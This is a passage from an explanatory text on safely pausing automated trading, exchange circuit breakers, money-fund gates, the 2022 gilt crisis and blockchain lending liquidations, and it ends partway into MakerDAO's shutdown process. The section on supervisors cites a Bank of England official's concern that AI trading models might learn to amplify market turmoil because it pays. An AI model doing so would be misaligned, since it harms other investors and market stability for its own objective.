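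$100 million × 2% × √(1/6.5) ≈ $0.78 million

If the firm sells everything at once, its own selling pushes the price down. A common rule of thumb makes this cost proportional to the square root of the position's share of daily volume. With a coefficient of one, the cost is

$100 million × 2% × √0.1 ≈ $0.63 million

The $0.63 million for selling is an expected cost, while the $0.78 million for waiting is the typical size of a change that could be a gain or a loss, so the smaller figure does not by itself make selling the better choice. If price changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the firm has about a 21% chance of losing more than $0.63 million in the hour. On average, it loses nothing by waiting, but it will still have to pay to sell afterwards.

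Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the eventual sale. The firm might use the hour to check its records or find a buyer for the whole block. How long it can wait depends on how much it can afford to lose. A firm with $50 million of spare capital has time to look, but one with $2 million has about a 16% chance of losing all of it over one trading day.

Hedging can reduce the risk of taking longer to close the position. If the firm sells the right amount of index futures whose returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the stock's, the remaining risk is √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of what it was. That reduces the one-hour figure from $0.78 million to $0.47 million. Index futures are usually cheaper to trade in large amounts than a single stock, but the firm then has two positions to close, and the hedge may fail if bad news affects only the company whose stock it holds.

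### A schedule between the two extremes

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published a standard method for spreading out such a sale in 2000. Their model assumes that selling faster moves the price further, while selling more slowly leaves more of the position exposed. The firm minimises

expected cost + λ × variance of the outcome

where λ expresses how much it dislikes risk. If x(t) is the amount still held at time t, the two parts are

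expected cost = η ∫ (dx/dt)² dt

variance = σ² ∫ x² dt

Here η measures how strongly the speed of selling affects the price, and σ is the volatility. The model also allows for a permanent effect on the price, but under its assumptions that costs the same whatever the schedule. For a position X and a deadline T, the best schedule is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), where κ = √(λσ²/η)

With κ close to zero, this is a straight line, so the firm sells at an even pace until the deadline. As κ rises, the firm sells more at the start and less later. Selling early reduces risk because the firm has no exposure to later price changes on shares it has already sold.

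The square-root rule does not include the speed of selling, so the example needs one more assumption. Suppose the $0.63 million is the cost of selling the whole position evenly over one hour, which would be about two-thirds of an average hour's trading. With a deadline at the end of the day, the model gives:

| Plan | Expected cost | Risk (one standard deviation) | Still held after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
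| Hold all day | Nothing yet | $2.0 million | $100 million |
| Sell evenly all day | $0.10 million | $1.15 million | $85 million |
| Almgren–Chriss, κ = 0.5 per hour | $0.16 million | $0.78 million | $60 million |
| Almgren–Chriss, κ = 1 per hour | $0.32 million | $0.55 million | $37 million |
| Sell evenly within one hour | $0.63 million | $0.45 million | Nothing |

Compared with selling evenly over the day, the schedule with κ = 0.5 reduces the risk by about a third and raises the expected cost by about $60,000. Selling evenly over 3.9 hours would have the same expected cost as that schedule, but a risk of $0.90 million instead of $0.78 million.

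Both volatility (σ) and market impact (η) can change sharply in a crisis. If volatility alone doubles, κ doubles and the firm should sell faster. If each trade also moves the price four times as much, κ and the selling schedule return to what they were, but the expected cost is four times as high and the risk is twice as high. A firm that updates its estimate of volatility but not of market impact will sell too fast when buyers are scarce.

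The schedule also depends on X, the size of the position. If the faulty program has recorded $100 million but the firm owns only $60 million, selling the recorded amount would leave the firm $40 million short. The selling program therefore needs its own code, order limits and position record.

### When the halted program is the hedge

A hedging program can keep an options book nearly free of risk from small price changes, but the book can become riskier once the program stops. Suppose a firm has sold call options on 1 million shares priced at $100. Each option gains about 50 cents when the share price rises by $1, which is a delta of about 0.5. The firm owns 500,000 shares, so its gain on the shares cancels its loss on the options.

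Delta changes with the share price. Suppose it rises by 0.04 for each dollar the share gains and falls by the same amount for each dollar it loses. This rate is called gamma. The hedging program has to buy shares as the price rises and sell them as it falls. If it halts, a price change of D dollars in either direction costs the firm roughly

½ × 0.04 × D² × 1,000,000 = $20,000 × D²

With a daily volatility of 2%, a typical $2 change costs the firm $80,000, which should be covered by what customers paid for the options. A $6 change costs $720,000. After a steady rise of $4, the unhedged firm has lost $320,000, compared with $80,000 if the program had adjusted the hedge after every dollar. The firm also owns 160,000 fewer shares than it needs, so it loses more with each further dollar the price rises.

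Continuing to hedge can lose more money than halting. If the price rises by $4 and then returns to $100, a program that adjusts its hedge at every $1 move buys high and sells low, losing $160,000, while a halted book returns to its starting value. In this simple model, halting does not change the average loss but makes a very large loss more likely.

If the hedging program itself fails, the firm should switch it off immediately and have a trader or a simple backup program take over the hedging the same day. It should act immediately because an hour without hedging costs an average of about $12,000, while Knight's faulty program cost Knight an average of about $170,000 a second. The firm should be more reluctant to leave the book unhedged overnight, when the price could jump before anyone can trade.

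If a different program is faulty, such as the one that quotes option prices, the firm should stop that program and keep the hedging program running. A kill switch that can only stop everything would create a new risk by stopping the hedging too.

### What supervisors say about AI traders

A firm that uses a neural network to trade may have trouble telling when to stop it. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described how a tiny change in market prices might flip such a model from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching would find it very hard to tell whether the model had made an error or responded to real information. Hall was describing a possible future, not anything already visible in the market. He concluded that these programs must have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill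 switch.

The trigger should therefore not depend on understanding the trade. A firm can measure losses, position size and order rate without knowing why a model is selling. But limits on these will sometimes stop a model that was right.

Hall also worried that many AI traders would react alike. If firms converge on similar models and data, a shock could make them all sell at once. Similar stop-loss rules could have the same effect, so the controls that protect each firm might make a crash worse. A model might even learn to add to turmoil because it is profitable. In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee also warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress.

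Supervisors have been more specific about controls inside each firm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of algorithmic trading controls in August 2025, which Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* treats as parallel to the EU's work. The EU authority did its own review in 2024, two years after a flash crash in the Nordic markets, and found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

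ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what supervisors expect of firms. Firms should have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override. To prevent loops when a program splits up an order, a check should compare the running total of the smaller orders with the original. That check would have caught Knight's fault. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

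The briefing says some firms already use neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional programs then act on these signals, often with no human intervention. Hall had called a related arrangement less dangerous than letting a network trade directly, because the program that carries out the trades is more predictable. But a predictable program will still act on a bad signal, and ESMA wants firms to allow for this when they design their limits. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

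These expectations apply to one firm at a time, so they do little about many firms selling together. Suppose ten firms each hold the $100 million position from the earlier example, and the same fall in price triggers all their stop limits. Together they try to sell a full day's volume. Under the square-root rule, the cost rises from 0.63% to 2%, so each firm loses $2 million instead of $0.63 million. Every firm's control worked as designed, but each firm had estimated its cost as if it were the only seller.

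Freezing is also dangerous if the ten firms are the stock's main buyers and sellers, because their cancelled orders leave almost nobody for other investors to trade with. A single firm cannot pause trading for everyone, as an exchange can, or tell from its own records how many others have set similar limits. Hall therefore called for stress tests of the whole system as well as of individual firms, and for tests for hidden tendencies in a model to amplify shocks. A firm can prepare by calculating its exit cost assuming that several others are selling too, and by keeping enough capital to sell more slowly than they do.

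## Pausing a market and keeping money available

An exchange that halts trading prevents everyone from selling at once, which a single firm's kill switch cannot do. But the halt also prevents people from selling shares when they need the money to pay a bill.

### How an exchange stops and restarts trading

US exchanges pause trading in two ways. Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares and share options when the S&P 500 index falls a set distance below the previous day's close. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group*, which the MWCB Working Group (2021) of exchanges and industry advisers wrote for the SEC, sets out the thresholds:

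| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day. The rules began as a pilot in 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in March 2022 with its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

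The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the price bands that apply to single shares. The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes, and for most large companies the bands lie 5% either side of it. A share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading in that share stops for five minutes unless traders fill or cancel those orders before the countdown ends. In 2025, about one in nine countdowns ended in a pause (10,763 of 97,195).

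Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that loses 4% every five minutes stays inside its bands but is down 39% after an hour.

Both kinds of halt are passive stops. The active part is the reopening auction. During the halt, the exchange collects orders without matching them, then picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose the orders for a share add up as follows:

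| Price | Shares wanted at this price | Shares offered at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| $22 | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| $21 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The share reopens at $22. In continuous trading, a seller who arrived a second before the buyers would have had to accept whatever bids were there. Some exchanges also set a collar, a price range within which the auction must settle, and extend the auction if the price would fall outside it. After the halts of March 2020, exchange-traded products that reopened without such an extension were more likely to hit their price bands again within half an hour. Nasdaq has since adopted such extensions.

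The newest rules cover overnight trading, which NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges were due to start on 6 December 2026, running from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for those hours. The lower band is 20% below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and falls to $45 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $36 and $60.

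Trading does not pause automatically if the price reaches a night band. The exchange that lists the share may halt it, but the halt then lasts until at least 4 a.m. This is reasonable in a market with few traders, since an auction at 2 a.m. might attract very few buyers. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

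That rule made the program sell faster as the market got worse. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, much of it from fast traders passing contracts among themselves. A program that sells a fixed share of volume responds to this trading as if there were plenty of buyers, but by 2:45:28 p.m. buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's figure. The hedge was an active fallback of the kind described in the previous section, and its lack of a price limit helped turn the market's decline into a crash.

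Stop-loss orders then drove the price down further. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given by the chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, describes the last second before trading paused. An order to sell 150 contracts if the price reached 1,062 lowered the price enough to trigger other stop-loss orders, which took it to 1,059. That triggered another 150-contract order, which took it to 1,056. The next trades would have triggered more stop-loss orders, but CME's software detected the chain and stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter new orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

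CME has an obvious interest in crediting its own mechanism, and a price so far below its earlier level might have recovered anyway. But the pause broke a specific chain of cause and effect, and the price turned at that point. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had access to the exchange's records of who traded, also favour short pauses followed by auctions.

Individual shares had no such coordinated protection. At 2:46:10 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting firm. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares traded at one cent on another venue. Duffy believes orders bypassed the slowed exchange and went to venues with fewer buyers. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

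The market-wide breaker did not help either. It was then triggered by falls in the Dow Jones index, which was down 9.16% at its lowest, according to the SEC, short of the first threshold of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. Regulators responded with the price bands, which bind every venue, and with lower market-wide thresholds that apply until later in the day.

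### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls abroad. Between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous close, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index itself did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

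Instead, trading stopped one security at a time. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading in those 327 stopped more than three times each on average, but 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

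A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, nearly half of the holdings listed on the New York Stock Exchange did not start trading at the opening. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $100 at the last known prices, but the half that has not opened could turn out to be 10% lower. The basket might then be worth only $95, and a trader who buys the fund at $96 cannot sell the unopened half to lock in a profit. A cautious trader bids less than $95 or does not bid. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that, according to the chair of the SEC, some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

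Late openings cannot fully explain the volatility, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. Repeated halts in the funds themselves probably contributed, since a trader who buys a fund may be unable to sell it a minute later.

A similar gap could open at night. Under limits that CME adopted in 2020, S&P 500 futures cannot fall more than 7% overnight, while a fund that holds the same shares can now fall 20%. If the fund fell more than 7%, traders would lose their main way of hedging it.

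### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of January 2016, it halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when the index fell 7%. On 4 January, the index reached both thresholds in one afternoon, with only minutes of trading between them. On 7 January, it fell 5% soon after the market opened. When trading resumed, the index hit the 7% threshold almost at once, closing the market within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

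On 27 October 1997, the first US circuit breaker stopped trading after the Dow fell 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and 24 minutes after that the fall reached the second threshold, about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports a consensus that the thresholds were too low, and that setting them so close together and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling. In 1998, the exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

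The spacing matters even if nobody panics. If prices move at random with a daily volatility of σ, the chance that an index falls a further distance d within a day is roughly

2 × N(−d/σ)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 4%, a plausible figure for a crisis, an index that has just reopened has a 62% chance of falling another 2 points, the gap between China's thresholds. It has only a 13% chance of falling another 6, the gap between the first two US thresholds today.

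The US breaker went off four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and never reached its second level. Falls are from the previous close:

| Date | First halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism mostly worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The weak point was the link to the futures market, where CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the four delays. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its futures five minutes before shares resume trading, so that the share auctions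 can use futures prices as a reference.

It is less certain whether the halts calmed traders. The Working Group concludes that they appear to have done so, because prices were less volatile after trading reopened. But markets are usually most volatile just after they open, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so some calming was likely anyway. The group also says in its summary that volatility settled near January's level, but in its analysis it found this only for exchange-traded products. The volatility of other shares settled near its level in the turbulent weeks around the halts. The index fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. These falls do not mean the halts failed, because a breaker is meant to give buyers time to arrive, and the news was bad.

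### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders place their orders earlier because they fear being unable to trade during a halt.

Suppose a firm has to sell some shares today. Selling at once instead of gradually costs it an extra c, and being caught in a halt costs K. If the chance of a halt is p, the firm should sell at once when

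p × K > c

If rushing to sell would cost a firm $50,000 and an overnight closure would cost it $500,000, the firm should rush once the chance of closure passes 10%. If a 15-minute halt would cost it only $20,000, it should never rush. Each firm that rushes pushes the price down and makes it more likely that trading will stop. On this reasoning, a threshold that closes the market for the day should give firms a much stronger reason to rush than one that pauses it briefly.

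More recent theory also supports the critics. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model investors who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow to buy, and have to cut their holdings before a halt because they cannot trade during it. In the model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold that triggers a halt, and makes them more likely to reach it.

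Evidence from actual trading is mixed. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits by David Cho and colleagues found that share prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weakly towards the lower one, the one that matters in a crash. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee cited signs that selling in China had intensified near the 7% threshold, and proposed raising the first US threshold to 10%.

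By contrast, a study of March 2020 by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. One member, who had sat on the 2016 subcommittee, changed their mind after seeing the new data. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached and which should be the most dangerous by the reasoning above.

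The Working Group's argument does not fully support its conclusion. The group reasons that the thresholds were not attracting the index because it kept falling after the halts and stopped at various levels. But a magnet effect would occur before a halt, and the March halts offer little chance to observe one. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, when most shares had not traded. On 9 and 12 March, futures had already hit their limit overnight. Traders watched the index approach the threshold only on 18 March, over about two hours.

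Counting how often the index went on to reach a threshold cannot settle the question either. In the years the Working Group examined, the S&P 500 fell at least 6% on five days and at least 7% on four of those. The random-movement formula gives the same 80% chance of falling the last percentage point without any magnet effect. Studies that look only at days with a halt have a related problem, because prices on those days were bound to be falling fast just before the halt.

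China's two bad days most strongly suggest a magnet effect, but they had other causes too. Investors were worried about a falling currency and weak factory data, and a ban on selling by large shareholders was about to expire. The closely spaced thresholds also made a second halt likely even without a magnet effect. Brief, widely spaced halts do not seem to have produced a clear magnet effect, while the risk from all-day closures is plausible but largely untested.

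### Bills that fall due while the market is shut

The cost K is highest for firms that need cash. A halt stops sales, but it does not postpone wages, loan repayments or margin calls, which are demands for more cash to back a position that has lost value. *Liquidity preservation* means keeping enough cash within reach to meet these payments until selling is possible again. For a firm with open positions, it is one of the conditions of a safe state. If C is the firm's cash at the start, and R(t) and P(t) are its total receipts and payments up to time t, it needs

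C + R(t) − P(t) ≥ 0

at every moment until it can sell something and collect the proceeds.

Suppose a firm owns $60 million of shares and has $12 million in cash when a 20% fall closes the market on Monday morning:

| Time | Event | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Margin call of $5 million | $7 million |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | Pays $4 million for shares it bought earlier | $3 million |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Clients withdraw $6 million | −$3 million |
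| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | A borrower repays $5 million | $2 million |

The firm has enough money over the two days as a whole, but it defaults on Tuesday morning. Selling shares when the market reopens at 9:30 a.m. would not help, because US share trades settle one business day later and the cash would arrive on Wednesday. A $3 million loan against its shares, arranged beforehand, would prevent the default. A firm would miss this problem if it tested only its total cash over the period or counted its shares as money.

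### Why US regulators removed redemption gates

Many firms keep spare cash in money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw every day. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC introduced a circuit breaker for them. From 2016, a fund that held mostly private debt could charge a withdrawal fee or suspend withdrawals (a "gate") for up to ten business days if its weekly liquid assets, which it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets.

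The funds published this percentage every day, so investors could watch the gate approach. Take a fund with $1 billion, of which $400 million is liquid. If it pays investors from its liquid assets, it reaches the threshold after withdrawals of w, where

(400 − w) / (1,000 − w) = 0.3

This gives $143 million, about 14% of the fund. An investor who needs cash on Friday to pay wages has good reason to withdraw on Wednesday, while 86% of the money is still in the fund.

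In March 2020, investors withdrew roughly 30% of the assets of publicly offered institutional prime money market funds in two weeks. Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that withdrawals accelerated as a fund's liquid assets approached 30% of its total assets, the level below which it could suspend withdrawals. To stay above that level, some managers sold longer-term debt into a falling market rather than use the reserve the rule required them to hold. The prospect of a suspension caused the harm, since no fund actually suspended withdrawals.

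This is better evidence of a magnet effect than the evidence from the stock market, because funds were at different distances from the threshold in the same week. It is still imperfect, since a fund that is losing investors for other reasons also runs down its liquid assets.

In July 2023, the SEC abolished these temporary gates and cut the link between fees and the 30% level. It raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50% and for daily liquid assets from 10% to 25%. Institutional funds of this type must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost to the fund is negligible. The fee is meant to make departing investors pay for the asset sales they cause, so they gain less by leaving first. The 5% trigger could still cause a smaller rush, but investors cannot watch the day's withdrawals add up as they could watch a published percentage.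 Funds can still suspend withdrawals if they are closing permanently.

### Buying bonds to stop forced sales

In September 2022, British pension funds needed cash so quickly that pausing the market would have made things worse. Many had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts (British government bonds) than their investors' money alone could buy. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, the price of 30-year gilts fell, and their yields rose by more than a percentage point in a few days.

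An LDI fund with £100 million of long gilts and £70 million of debt has £30 million of investors' money. If gilts lose 20% of their value, roughly the effect of a one-point rise in yields on a bond with a duration of 20 years, the fund has £80 million of gilts and only £10 million of investors' money. The ratio of gilts to investors' money rises from 3.3 to 8. To get back to 3.3, the fund can either sell £47 million of gilts or obtain £14 million in cash from the pension schemes that invest in it.

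The pension schemes generally had the assets, and higher yields had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed. But many needed days or weeks to move the money, and lenders wanted it at once. So the funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down and led lenders to demand more. The Bank of England later estimated that, without its help, LDI funds would probably have had to sell at least £50 billion of gilts quickly, in a market that had been trading about £12 billion a day.

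A halt would have blocked those sales without cancelling the demands for cash. On 28 September, the Bank instead offered to buy up to £5 billion of long gilts a day until 14 October, and 30-year yields fell by about a percentage point that day. It later doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts, but in total it bought only £19.3 billion. Much of the effect came from the promise to buy, because funds no longer had to sell ahead of one another. The Bank resold everything by mid-January 2023.

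The fixed end date was risky because the selling could have resumed the next day. But it also pushed pension schemes to send cash and LDI funds to reduce their debt before it passed, and most did. The rescue still had a drawback, because a fund that expects the central bank to step in has less reason to hold its own cash.

In 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee therefore recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. By the same rough arithmetic, such a rise would halve the value of the gilts in the example, so the fund would have to hold less than twice its own money in gilts, rather than 3.3 times, to withstand it. Since January 2025, the Bank has also had a facility for lending cash to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds against their gilts in a crisis, so that they can meet margin calls without selling them.

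## Pausing automated lending without leaving bad debt

A bank that holds bonds as collateral can wait before selling them. Lending programs on a blockchain let anyone seize and sell a borrower's collateral at any hour, as soon as a formula permits it, unless somebody has paused the program. Like a kill switch, a pause doesn't remove the existing risk. The loans stay open, and their collateral can lose value while nobody can act.

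### How a program lends against collateral

On Aave, a lending program that runs on several blockchains, a loan works as follows:

1. Depositors put tokens into a shared pool and earn interest.
2. A borrower deposits other tokens as collateral and borrows from the pool.
3. A price feed, or oracle, reports what the collateral and the debt are worth.
4. The program calculates the loan's health factor.
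5. If the health factor is below 1, anyone may repay some or all of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This is liquidation.

Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

Suppose a borrower puts up $150 of collateral with a threshold of 80% and borrows $100. The health factor is 150 × 0.8 / 100 = 1.2. If the collateral falls 25% in value to $112.50, the health factor falls to 0.9. A liquidator can then repay the $100 and, with a 5% bonus, take $105 of collateral. The borrower keeps the borrowed $100 and the remaining $7.50 of collateral, and the depositors lose nothing.

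If somebody pauses everything until the fall reaches 40%, the collateral is worth $90, so at least $10 of the loan becomes bad debt. The bonus increases the loss, because a liquidator who wants 5% will pay only $85.71 for the collateral, which leaves $14.29 unpaid.

According to DeFi Saver's *Liquidations on Aave*, liquidators can take at most half of a position while its health factor is between 0.95 and 1, provided that the collateral and the debt are each worth at least $2,000. At 0.95 or below, they can take all of it. With a 5% bonus and the same threshold, repaying half the debt raises a health factor of 0.97 to 1.10.

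The bonus has to cover transaction fees and attract a liquidator quickly. Aave explains that in the newest version of the program, the bonus rises as the health factor falls, so that liquidators deal with the riskiest loans first. But the bonus comes out of the same collateral that secures the debt. At a health factor of 0.9, the collateral in the example exceeds the debt by 12.5%, so a bonus larger than that would create bad debt.

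### Four functions, four different pauses

| Function paused | What the pause prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| New loans | Borrowing against collateral that may be worthless | Borrowers cannot refinance |
| Withdrawals | A run on the pool, or theft from it | Depositors cannot reach their money |
| Repayments and extra collateral | Misuse of a flaw in that part of the code | Borrowers cannot rescue their loans |
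| Liquidations | Sales at a wrong price | Collateral can fall below the debt |

Pausing new loans is usually the least disruptive of these options and the obvious place to start. Pausing repayments is hard to justify unless the repayment code is faulty, because the pool needs those repayments.

If repayments stop while liquidations continue, a borrower who has the money to save a loan cannot use it, and a liquidator can take the collateral and the bonus. That is unfair to the borrower and makes depositors no safer than a repayment would have.

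Pausing liquidations as well protects borrowers for the moment, but passes the risk to depositors. Once a loan's health factor reaches 1, its collateral can fall by a further

1 − threshold × (1 + bonus)

before it no longer covers the debt and the bonus. With a threshold of 80% and a bonus of 5%, that is 16%. If the collateral has a daily volatility of 4% and price changes are normally distributed, the chance that the loan has used up this margin by the end of a pause is 0.003% after one day, 2.3% after four and 9% after nine. In a crash with a daily volatility of 12%, it is 9% after a single day. Large falls are more common than a normal distribution implies, so the true figures are probably higher.

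Designers can avoid most of these problems by building separate switches. Maple's *Emergency Pause* describes a lending program whose managers can pause everything, a single contract, or everything except a named function. They could, for example, pause everything except repayment.

### Time to repay after a pause

Aave's own pause in November 2023 was less selective. After a security incident on 4 November, Aave paused an older version of the program until the 13th. Its developer, BGD Labs, wrote in a post reproduced by Goverland that pausing an asset blocks every action, including liquidation, and that ending the pause restores them all at once. Borrowers whose health factor had dropped below 1 during the pause would have had to repay before liquidators' bots acted.

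The developers therefore added a grace period. Aave's *Liquidations Grace Sentinel activation* (2023) explains that the Guardian, a group with emergency powers, can set one for each asset. During this period, nobody can liquidate a loan that has the asset as its collateral or debt, but borrowers can repay or add collateral.

A longer grace period is fairer to borrowers but gives prices more time to fall. Gauntlet and Chaos Labs' *Grace Sentinel Recommendations* (2023), from two firms that advised Aave on risk, recommended three hours for WETH, a tokenised form of ether. Gauntlet estimated that the affected accounts had only about $60,000 of debt open to liquidation, so a three-hour delay put little money at risk. Even at a daily volatility of 12%, the chance of losing a full 16% margin in three hours is below 0.01%, so nearly all the risk came from the nine-day pause. But some of those loans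 had already used part of their margin, and a fall in prices just before reopening would have been a reason to shorten the grace period.

The three-hour period only helps borrowers who know about it. *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023* (2023), the forum thread about the incident, told users a day ahead to watch for updates and warned that the period might be slightly longer or shorter because people had to operate it.

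A grace period can also run out while borrowers are unable to repay. CodeHawks' *Liquidation Grace Period Can Be Unfairly Shortened By Protocol Pause* (2025), an audit finding about another lending program, describes a grace period that gave borrowers time to repay after a liquidation began but kept running during a pause. If the period were 72 hours and the pause lasted 48, the borrower would have only 24 hours to repay. Any pause that blocks repayment should also suspend the grace period.

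### When the liquidation is what fails

Liquidation can cause damage just as a pause can, as it did at MakerDAO on 12 March 2020. MakerDAO is a lending program whose borrowers lock collateral in "vaults" and create Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Bots called keepers were supposed to bid Dai for the collateral of failed vaults.

Crypto prices fell by more than half in 36 hours, and the Ethereum blockchain became so congested that transactions were delayed or failed. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) says that about four keepers were active. The one run by the Maker Foundation had technical problems for hours, and another ran out of Dai. The remaining two submitted bids barely above zero, and some of those won because nobody else was bidding.

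The crash set off 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 vaults and left MakerDAO short by about 5.4 million Dai. MakerDAO covered the shortfall by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR, its voting token, so existing MKR holders bore the loss through dilution. Some vault owners lost all their collateral. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* reports that they got nothing back.

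A pause would have been better here. If the collateral in a vault with $105 of collateral and $100 of debt sells for a near-zero bid, the system loses almost $100. If liquidation is paused until the collateral's value has halved again, to $52.50, the loss is $47.50. Pausing liquidations makes sense when an auction now would raise less than the collateral is likely to fetch later. This is rarely true in a working market, but it was true for several hours that day.

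MakerDAO later replaced the auctions. Under the old design, bidders' Dai stayed locked until someone outbid them or the auction ended, so a few keepers soon ran out of Dai. MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module* describes auctions in which the price starts high and drops until someone buys, and the sale settles immediately. Bidders need no Dai of their own, because they can sell the collateral elsewhere within the same transaction and pay with the proceeds. The new design also limits how much collateral can be up for auction at a time, which reduces the cost of rapid selling.

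In the documentation's example, the feed price is $1,000 and the auction starts at $1,200. If the auction price drops by 1% a minute, it passes $1,000 after about 18 minutes. The auction has to restart once the price falls below $720, so nobody can win with a bid near zero. But the feed runs one to two hours behind the market. If the true price is already $600, nobody will buy above $720, and the auction will keep restarting until the feed catches up, which amounts to an unplanned pause.

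The new module can also stop in stages, blocking first new liquidations, then restarts of old auctions as well, and finally all purchases. MakerDAO's *Breaker Price Tolerance* adds that anyone may halt new auctions if the next price in the queue is below a set fraction of the current one. With the fraction at 0.5, a price drop of more than half between two updates can trigger the halt. This is a sensible defence against a corrupted price feed, but in a real crash of that speed it would stop liquidations just as they became urgent.

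### A shutdown designed in advance

MakerDAO also had an end state for the whole system. Most programs can only be paused and restarted, but its emergency shutdown was a procedure for closing for good and returning everyone's money. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* sets it out in nine steps, which come down to these:
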